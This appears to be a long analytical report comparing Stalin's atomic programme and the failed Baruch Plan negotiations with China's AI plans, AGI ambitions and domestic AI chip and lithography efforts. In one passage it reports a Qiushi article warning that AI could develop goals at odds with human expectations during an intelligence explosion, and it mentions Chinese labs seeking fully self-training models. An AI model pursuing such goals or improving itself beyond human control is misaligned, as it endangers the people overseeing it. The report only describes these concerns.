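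Truman's cabinet took up the question on 21 September. Stimson did not explain himself very clearly, and some of those present thought he wanted to give the bomb to the Soviets. Robert Patterson supported him afterwards in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Truman instead entrusted the matter to the United Nations, the route Stimson had most wanted to avoid. Stimson had predicted that Moscow would not take a proposal seriously if it came out of "loose debates" among many small countries.

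It is hard to guess how Stalin would have responded to Stimson's offer. A freeze in September 1945 would have left the Americans with working bombs, impounded on their own soil, and the plants and experience to make more, while the Soviets had only a laboratory project and a decree. But Stimson said nothing about inspection or penalties, so Stalin could have signed and kept building in secret, and the Americans would have learned very little from his acceptance.

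### A commission, and not much else

The first American proposal on the bomb to reach Stalin was to set up a commission. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took it to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945. Byrnes had earlier expected the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position with the Soviets, and according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he began to favor cooperation when he found that it did not.

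The proposal was based on a fuller plan that Bush had drawn up in November. Countries would first exchange basic science, then accept UN inspection and gradually exchange industrial knowledge. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Bush fixed the stages to protect the Americans, who would give up their weapons only after everything else was in place. Byrnes left key passages about the stages out of the version he presented in Moscow. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to restore them.

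The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, then surprised Byrnes by agreeing to the commission. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that Moscow insisted on one condition, which was that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Most members of the General Assembly, which decided by majority, were closer to Washington.

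Their readiness to agree is not an encouraging sign, because they had agreed to very little. In his Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway calls the talks "a kind of scheduling discussion". He finds that Moscow and Washington never discussed the substance of the problem between Hiroshima and June 1946. During those ten months the Soviet programme grew from a few laboratories into a national industry.

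### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

After returning from Moscow, Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, supplied most of the ideas. Their report of March 1946 was the most detailed American plan for international control.

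The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could work, because if countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to catch every diversion to weapons. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a large lead. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel. The consultants hoped that this fuel could not be used in bombs, but within weeks other scientists correctly told them that it could.

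The United States would have kept making bombs until the authority existed. But Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that, once the plan was in full operation, the country would have lost nearly everything that gave it its lead. The plan deliberately left out any mention of punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan at the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. His version would have required Moscow to accept inspection first, beginning with a survey of Soviet resources. It would also have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so that a country caught breaking the rules could not block its own punishment. Baruch wanted that punishment to be "immediate, swift,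 and sure", and he did not rule out an atomic attack. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

American officials saw this as a remarkable offer. The United States, the only country with the bomb, was proposing to hand it over eventually, while it was rapidly bringing its soldiers home and many Soviet troops remained in Europe. The officials thought they could not give up the weapon on trust.

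The Baruch Plan looked to Moscow like a way of making the American monopoly permanent, because of the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, compared it to a card game in which the Soviets held two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to show both before Washington decided whether to go on playing. Wallace may not have known that Soviet geologists were still searching for ore, and that a survey would have shown how little they had found at home. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the arrangement as a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have pulled out halfway having lost very little, while a Soviet Union that had stopped work would have been years behind.

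Stopping halfway was one danger. Another was that, even if everyone kept their word to the end, American scientists would still know from experience how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists would not.

The two delegations spent much of their time arguing about the veto, but it probably did not matter much. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch was wrong to insist on a clause removing it. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. According to the review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Stalin would have found the plan unacceptable even without that clause.

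### Gromyko's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the sequence of Baruch's plan. Every country would promise not to make, hold or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Governments would consider how to check compliance only afterwards. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

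The Soviet plan would have required the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, to destroy them and then trust Stalin, who was building one as fast as he could. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think Moscow never expected the Americans to accept and proposed the plan for propaganda, perhaps also hoping to learn about the American programme.

The Soviet position did shift a little that autumn. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the Soviet Union was losing the argument because it seemed to oppose any verification. Two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved Molotov's suggestion of "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which includes the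 cables, Holloway points out that Stalin wanted to deprive Washington of any political gain from its monopoly, and that a coherent counter-proposal would help him do so whether or not he wanted an agreement. Inspectors subject to a Soviet veto would not have reassured the Americans much.

The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev was blunter in private. He told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his country wanted to be free to do as it liked, "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy history. The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow's veto in the Security Council meant that the plan had effectively failed. The first Soviet reactor had started up that same month.

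### The case that Stalin would have built it anyway

Holloway changed his mind on this question. When he began writing *Stalin and the Bomb*, he was "very much of the Niels Bohr view", but he "ended up not being of that view". In the 2018 interview, he concluded, "Stalin, I think would have wanted his own bomb."

Part of Holloway's reasoning concerns Bohr's belief that every government would see the bomb as a common threat. Holloway finds it very hard to imagine Stalin thinking that way, and adds that Truman didn't either. Other historians' work on Stalin supports Holloway. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and thought he could either catch up or compensate with larger armies. He also understood "scientific exchange" mainly as a way of getting information from the Americans. The Cold War International History Project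 (1994) published a report that Beria sent Stalin in 1945 on an espionage approach to Bohr.

Stalin also had reason to refuse because he was determined not to give way under pressure. He criticised Molotov for being too soft on the West, and in 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He was likely to see an American offer backed by an atomic monopoly as part of that pressure.

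Gromyko, who had negotiated for Stalin, was certain forty years later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Historians often quote this, with reason, but Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. His remark is therefore evidence of what Stalin would do while the Americans kept their bombs, which is the only situation he ever faced.

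Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko reach a similar conclusion in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. According to a summary on the Rising Powers Initiative site, Stalin "would stop at nothing to build his own bomb". But they also put some of the blame on American politics. Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, then found that pursuing it would be political suicide, especially once the public heard about Soviet atomic spies. A Times Higher Education review of the book finds the two historians "perhaps reluctant" to call the outcome inevitable.

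Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. One was an inspection problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. Any scheme open enough to assure the Americans that Stalin had no secret programme would have exposed more of his country than he thought safe. The circumstances in which they think control might have succeeded are very different from what happened. Their examples include rough military equality between the two powers, or a Soviet Union content with junior status, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. They also warn that historians have written far less about the Soviet side than the American one, so their conclusions about Stalin rest on a fairly small body of work.

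This evidence makes a strong case against renunciation but a weaker one against every possible agreement, because almost all of it comes from negotiations in which neither side expected to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes as well.

### The case that something was lost

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought American leaders had never properly tried to reach an agreement with the Soviets. In his history *Danger and Survival*, as reviewed in The New York Review of Books, he calls Roosevelt "the largest single cause of the absence of any serious communication with Russia" before Hiroshima, and Churchill's opposition the next largest. He finds a pattern of evasion under Truman, who passed the question to the UN and did not pursue serious negotiation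 after the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan. Overall, he judges that the Americans who made the decisions of 1945 were "overwhelmingly governed by the immediate not the distant prospect".

Bundy helped Stimson write his memoirs, so he was not a neutral judge of Stimson's memorandum. But one of his points does not depend on Stimson being right about Stalin. He observes that nobody in Washington seriously considered a much more modest deal that would have let the Soviets build bombs while limiting numbers and uses on both sides. Everyone was arguing about whether there should be national bombs at all. Baruch thought he had a winning weapon, and many scientists thought only complete control could save the world, which left little room for a compromise.

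One reason, according to Craig and Radchenko, is that both sides believed cooperation over the bomb had to be total, because half-measures would protect no one. If that belief was correct, Bundy's deal would have been worthless even if Stalin had signed it. But a limit on numbers is worth having if it makes the rivalry less dangerous, even if it doesn't protect everyone completely, and neither government tried to find out whether a limit could do that.

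The historian Martin Sherwin, who did much to draw attention to Bohr's campaign, looks at an earlier moment. A 2022 memorial essay published by SHAFR, the American society for historians of foreign relations, counts Bohr's attempt to have Roosevelt and Churchill "seek Stalin's cooperation before using the bomb" among the milestones of Sherwin's *A World Destroyed*. Timing was central to Bohr's plan, because in 1944 the three countries were still allies and nobody had bombed Hiroshima. Radchenko, who is no optimist about Stalin, writes that the implicit threat in Hiroshima made cooperation increasingly remote and the Cold War "practically inevitable". This suggests that an approach before August 1945 would have had a better chance than a later one, though that chance could still have been poor.

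Holloway's view falls between Bohr's and the pessimists'. He thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam that the Americans were working on the bomb, that they knew he was too, and that the two countries had to discuss what to do about it after the war. This might have eased some of what Holloway calls "the poisonous legacy of the bomb for U.S.-Soviet relations". He raises the objection that Stalin would probably have taken the news as a threat, and says he doesn't know, but he still thinks telling Stalin would have been the better move.

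### No bomb, a later bomb, or an earlier set of rules

The disagreement between these writers shrinks a good deal once one asks what exactly the offer was supposed to achieve.

Of the possible outcomes, the evidence comes closest to ruling out one in which the Soviets built no bomb. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building one, he would not let foreigners inspect the country, and the Americans would not disarm without inspection. Nothing in the files suggests a trade that could have overcome these obstacles. The Americans never offered to give up their bombs first, but no American president could have made that offer in 1946, and Stalin could have accepted it and kept building.

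An American offer might have led to **a slower Soviet bomb**, but the evidence is thin. Moscow's effort did respond to what the Americans did. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking Stalin for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and the enormous programme came only after Hiroshima. A Stalin who felt less threatened might have spent less and waited longer. But some of the proposals involved sharing science with him, which could have sped up the bomb, and Stimson openly accepted this risk. The Soviets were good at using what they were given. When the US government published its official account of the bomb project in August 1945, the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

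The evidence is least conclusive on whether an American offer could have led to **two armed states with earlier rules and less suspicion**, the outcome Stimson and Bundy cared about most. This outcome did not require Stalin to give up anything he was determined to have, though he might still have refused. The nearest thing to a Soviet answer is a draft directive of November 1948, which instructed Soviet diplomats to treat quotas on atomic production as useless unless governments also banned the weapons. But this was a negotiating position, taken when the Soviet Union had no bombs of its own to protect. Moscow did accept limits on its weapons in the 1960s and 1970s, under different leaders and with a large arsenal. How much earlier it would have accepted them after an American offer is a guess.

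Nearly all the documents that show Stalin's determination date from after 6 August 1945. They record how he behaved towards a country that had built the bomb without telling its Soviet ally and then used it on two cities. No one put Bohr's idea or the Interim Committee's to him, so we don't know how he would have responded. He already knew about the American project from his spies, so he would at least have been able to tell whether the Americans were being honest with him.

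## What did China commit itself to in its 2017 AI plan and afterwards?

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which runs to 2030. Unlike Stalin's secret decree of August 1945, which contained no deadline, the plan is public and has three. Four China specialists translated it for DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

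### Three stages to 2030

For each stage the State Council set a minimum size for the AI industry and described where Chinese research and regulation should stand.

| Deadline | Chinese AI compared with the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan | First norms and rules, in some areas |
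| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and norms |

The State Council also wanted China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" and occupying "the commanding heights of AI technology". This language is competitive, but the numerical targets are for the size of the industry, and none is for how capable an AI system should be.

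The State Council set these goals because economic growth was slowing and the population was ageing. It thought AI might become a new source of growth and help with medical care and pensions. Officials also expected AI to detect changes in the public mood early, which would help them keep order. In a section on military-civilian integration, the plan calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

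The State Council said in the plan that Chinese researchers already led the world in voice and visual recognition, but it acknowledged that China had no major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or high-end chips.

Self-reliance was not yet the main theme of the 2017 plan. Its four basic principles are "Technology-Led", "Systems Layout", "Market-Dominant" and "Open-Source and Open". The State Council encouraged foreign companies to open AI research centres in China and offered to help strong Chinese AI companies buy firms abroad.

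The State Council warned that AI could disrupt employment, invade privacy and cause problems in international relations, and told officials to "minimize risk". It ordered research into who is liable under civil and criminal law when an AI system does harm. It also wanted a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and methods for testing how risky and how interpretable a system is. Officials were to watch AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan mentions "robot alienation" once, as a problem for countries to study together. The term seems to mean robots departing from their makers' purposes. Much of this appears under the heading "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI", which fairly reflects the plan's priority of development over safety.

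### How such a plan works

The 2017 plan covers many projects and has no single budget. The State Council set the priorities and left ministries, provinces and companies to find most of the money. It gave the job of moving the plan forward to a new office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, which has much less power than Beria's committee, which could seize a half-built car factory.

Ministries then wrote their own plans. By January 2018 the industry ministry had issued a three-year action plan with more concrete measures, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several documents filling in the larger plan. The State Council organised research under the label "1 + N". The "1" was a new national project on basic theory and widely shared techniques. The "N" stood for existing programmes that would now do more for AI, including one for chips and basic software under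 a 2006–2020 science plan. Local governments were to run trials so that officials could copy whatever worked.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion".

The plan alone is therefore weak evidence of determination, but industries named in a national plan do benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that industries and technologies featured in a five-year plan are due to receive preferential financial and policy support. Mayors and bank managers who want to please Beijing can also use the plan to decide what to fund.

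### Did China meet the targets for 2025?

The evidence is patchy, and it is weakest for the targets with numbers in them.

China probably missed the State Council's target of "major breakthroughs" in basic theory by 2025, judging by its leaders' later statements. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China still needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and the government's plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats that aim. However, Chinese leaders might keep calling for breakthroughs even if the target had been met.

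China seems to have met about half of the legal target. In August 2025 the State Council told officials to "optimize" the systems for the security assessment and filing of AI products, so those systems were already running. But it also told them to advance AI legislation, and Xi had asked them in April to speed up work on laws and regulations.

Whether some Chinese technologies had reached a world-leading level depends on which ones are counted. In April 2025, Xi spoke of a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI strength but told officials to face the remaining gaps. By spring 2026, outside observers had noticed a change of mood. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still felt they were catching up with the United States.

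The targets for the size of the industry come without a definition of "core" or "related" industries. The government's review of the years 2021 to 2025 gives no figure for AI. It reports that the core digital industries, a much wider category, produced over 10.5 percent of a GDP of more than 140 trillion yuan, or roughly 15 trillion yuan. The target of 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry would be less than 3 percent of that. The target therefore looks modest, and China may well have passed it, but the comparison does not prove this because the two figures may not count output in the same way.

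### Self-reliance moves to the front

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. The Politburo holds study sessions about every six weeks, each on one subject, with an expert lecture and a speech by Xi. The headline of Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), lists Xi's instructions, starting with "Persist in Being Self-Reliant".

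Xi called for China to "win superiority in the field of AI" and to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software, the basic programs on which other software runs. He wanted the two to form an "autonomously controllable" system, one that no foreign government could disable or cut off from parts. For this he invoked the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", in which the state directs laboratories, universities and companies at a common task. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

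In 2017 the State Council listed chips as a weakness and openness as a principle. The United States then restricted sales of advanced chips, and by 2025 China's language had changed. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) discusses the first five-year plan since those controls, and its introduction says that Chinese ambitions in high technology go back decades. The 2006 science plan included a chip programme, which shows that Beijing wanted its own chips long before anyone cut off the supply. But the 2025 language, much more than the 2017 language, suggests that Beijing also saw dependence on foreigners as a danger.

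### AI Plus

Four months later the State Council issued its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a policy to put AI to use in nearly every part of Chinese life. The policy covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. It includes measures for crop breeding, virtual teachers, elder care and public tendering.

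The adoption targets are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China aims to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

Even if China met these targets early, that would be poor evidence of economic change. The percentages apply to "new generation smart terminal devices" and to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The State Council's examples of smart devices include cars, phones, computers, household appliances and wearables, so much of the 70 percent could come from people replacing their old phones. A factory could also count towards the target without AI having made it any more productive.

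AI Plus also calls for better models and "breakthrough innovation in AI chips", but it lists these after all the uses, in a part on supporting capabilities. Ministries have again followed with their own versions. The manufacturing version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims to apply three to five general-purpose large models deeply across the sector.

### The plan for 2026 to 2030

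China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the country's fifteenth five-year plan on 12 March 2026. The plan's third part is titled "Acceleration of High-Level Technology Self-Reliance and Self-Strengthening" in *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by the Chinese legal reform project EUCLERA.

The government uses its strongest wording for chips and other technologies where foreign suppliers have leverage. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Other translators, including the Congressional Research Service's, use "extraordinary measures". A later chapter calls for an "independent, controllable, and coordinated" system of computing hardware and software.

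The passages on AI itself are more varied and mostly calmer in tone. They include:

- high-performance AI chips, and research into algorithms whose decisions people can interpret;
- a national computing network, with the state buying or leasing computing power to help meet demand;
- feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters;
- support for agents, robots and models that handle images and sound as well as text, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI";
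- rules on deepfakes, and a system for managing AI risks over a product's whole life.

The plan lists eight fields of frontier science, including AI, quantum technology, nuclear fusion and space exploration. The Soviet leadership in 1946 was also rebuilding a country, but it had no comparable list of technologies competing with the bomb for first place. According to the defence publisher Janes, the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned systems.

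Under this plan, China seeks self-reliance without isolation. The government offers to open its research programmes and large scientific facilities to foreign scientists. It also promised to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which existed in Shanghai by July 2026.

### State money and private money

Neither the 2017 plan nor its successors give a total for state spending on AI, and the way China supports AI makes the total hard to calculate.

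The State Council decided in 2017 that the market should dominate funding and that public money should guide it. The plan for 2026 to 2030 keeps this approach. The government will raise the tax deduction for company research, buy more products that Chinese companies have developed independently, and use a national venture capital fund to steer investors. Each of these measures mixes public and private money. When a company claims the deduction, for example, the state gives up revenue, but the research appears in the accounts as private spending.

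The available totals are only a rough guide to how much money Chinese AI receives. China spends about 2.8 percent of its GDP on research and development, or nearly 4 trillion yuan a year, but that covers every field and every source of funds. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*, published in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* in November 2026, cites World Bank figures that put 91 percent of venture investment in AI in a few developed countries. If the Bank counts China as a developing country, as Beijing does, China's share is part of the remaining 9 percent. But venture investment excludes what the technology giants spend from their own revenue, so this figure doesn't show how much private money Chinese AI receives.

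Chinese companies build the AI models and have good commercial reasons to do so. State policy matters most where companies would otherwise choose differently, as with chips. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that China's leading AI companies want American computing power, especially for work that domestic chips cannot yet do, while security hawks in Beijing will accept it only as a stopgap.

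### Human-level AI, or AI in everything?

Analysts disagree about what this effort is for. Some think Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used across the economy. Others think Beijing, or at least China's leading companies, is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work, and perhaps superintelligence.

The government's specific, dated targets for adoption are the best evidence that China is aiming for wide use of AI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as "laser-focused" on domestic use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, contrasts the Chinese focus on particular industries with the billions that Americans are spending on pursuing superintelligence. Xi made a similar point when he opened an AI conference in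 Shanghai in July 2026. According to Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026), AI should empower every industry and become a "trusted tool" for humanity, safe and controllable.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025) rejects the contrast. It argues that Beijing sees frontier breakthroughs and wide use as two parts of one policy, in which breakthroughs secure control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wide use funds that effort and keeps the public content. It cites local AGI initiatives in Beijing and several provinces since 2020, and it interprets AI Plus as having written AGI-linked targets into national policy. The local initiatives do support this view. AI Plus is weaker evidence because its numerical targets concern devices and agents.

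The 15th Five-Year Plan is better evidence. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies the plan's phrase about "general AI" as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium also thinks "exploring" is a cautious verb, and that Beijing may not be convinced that making current models larger is the only route. Participants in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, observed that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages and that the Chinese is ambiguous. The plan also mentions a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but under brain science, in the same entry as treatments for brain disease.

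Chinese companies have been much less cautious. In the autumn of 2025 Alibaba publicly adopted both AGI and superintelligence as goals. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) presents this as a challenge to the common belief that China cares only about practical applications. Matt Sheehan was less impressed, telling NBC News in the same article that the goal was notable but "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Alibaba rents out computing power, so it benefits if customers believe they will need enormous amounts of it.

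That explanation works less well for what laboratory leaders were saying a year later. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. People usually expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it this way. Even so, the blogger's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

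The state began to use the term "superintelligence" too in 2026, though not to announce a goal. In January the *People's Daily* ran a column, *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (2026), which put that question to Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In September the Trump administration started calling AI "Super Intelligence", and China's foreign ministry responded that it "respects the U.S. formulation". *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduces the rest of the statement, in which the spokesperson kept using "artificial intelligence". The ministry was being polite about an American change of name, and its statement gives no information about what China is building.

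The November *Qiushi* article is more informative. It warns that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this might threaten human survival. The writer presumably thinks such an explosion could happen. But the article may represent the journal's view more than the government's, and its warning is unlikely to be meant as a target.

The state appears more focused on putting AI to wide use, and the companies on building AGI. Both readings of China's aims could be right, since the government has neither ordered the companies to build AGI nor told them to stop. Lee thinks Beijing sees agents as a chance to leapfrog the United States. Lee expects the government to tighten the rules and speed up development at the same time.

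However, a government short of chips would probably favour wide use of AI whatever its long-term aims, because helping farms and factories to use existing models takes less computing power than training a model to surpass the best American ones. China's government has committed itself only to studying whether to build the very large clusters in the five-year plan, perhaps because it doubts they are worthwhile or because it could not yet fill them with chips. If the shortage is the reason, the country's apparent lack of interest in superhuman AI may end when the shortage does.

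## How close is China to making its own AI chips?

Chinese companies can design and manufacture usable AI chips, but not nearly enough of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the electronics group that leads the domestic industry, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. It also estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips for the year depend on foreign memory, some of it smuggled.

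### Targets and money since 2015

In May 2015 China's State Council published Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country's manufacturing into more advanced products. The plan's target was for domestic suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Analysts usually apply these figures to chips, and by that measure China fell far short. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that chips made in China met about 16 percent of Chinese demand in 2020, and forecast that the share would still be below 20 percent in 2025. Chinese-owned companies met only about 6 percent of demand in 2020, because foreign firms such as Samsung and TSMC owned many of the plants in China.

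The government funds the industry mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It pools capital from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies, and buys stakes in chip firms. It raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) in 2014, 204 billion ($29 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The third round came after China had missed the 2020 target, and this persistence is better evidence of determination than the 2015 plan itself.

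The fund is only part of the spending. Chinese chipmakers bought a record $49.5 billion of manufacturing equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Chinese toolmakers won 35 percent of equipment orders in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above Beijing's target of 30 percent. Their share was over 40 percent for the machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films, but only 18 percent for lithography, and most of that was for older kinds of chip. In March 2026 four senior industry figures, including a co-founder of the chipmaker SMIC, jointly called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked the state to consolidate them.

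An AI chip depends on at least six things that China used to get mainly from abroad:

| Link in the chain | Main Chinese firms | Foreign product to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei | Nvidia's B300 |
| Lithography machines | Aishengna | ASML's immersion and EUV machines |
| Fabrication | SMIC | TSMC's 3-nanometre-class process |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, XMC | Memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
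| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | TSMC's CoWoS packaging |
| Software | Huawei, with CANN | Nvidia's CUDA |

### Chip design

Huawei's latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, was in mass production by early 2026. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI, which is half the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

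Tom's Hardware rates the Ascend 950PR, one of the two versions, more favorably, placing it between the H100 and Nvidia's later H200. The number format may explain much of the disagreement. The Ascend does about as many 4-bit operations a second as the H100 does 8-bit ones, and the H100 has no faster 4-bit mode. Four bits are often enough to run a finished model, but training usually needs more precision.

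Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by wiring more of them together. One of its systems joins 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a newer one joins up to 8,192. In the larger system, data passing between distant chips goes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works. In September 2026 the company brought forward the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026).

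### Lithography

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The most advanced machines China can buy, called immersion machines, use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A chipmaker can print finer circuits than the machine was designed for by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but each extra exposure takes time and risks an error.

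In July 2026 China began producing its own immersion lithography machines. The manufacturer is Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai that has absorbed teams from two earlier lithography firms, Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Dutch firm ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year.

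The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class circuits in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometres with several. These figures are names for generations of chip technology more than measurements. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier prototype to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. The first units are going to chipmakers for testing, but Aishengna has not shown a machine publicly or said how many wafers the machine can process per hour.

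The machine is not fully Chinese either. Many critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries have held down output in 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Huawei is paying for much of this work across the industry and persuading chipmakers to try the results. An analyst at the brokerage Bernstein described its role as "project management".

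### The secret machine in Shenzhen

The most advanced chips are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines and has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025.

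Former ASML engineers, including recently retired Chinese-born staff, built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. China had been recruiting chip experts abroad since 2019 with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). An optics institute in Changchun, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked out how to feed the light into the machine's optical system. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus if they succeed.

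The team salvaged some parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Extremely precise mirrors then focus the light. The Shenzhen machine could produce the light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics, because the team had struggled to get mirrors as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML. The team had also enlarged the prototype to get more power, making it many times larger than ASML's machines, which are about the size of a school bus.

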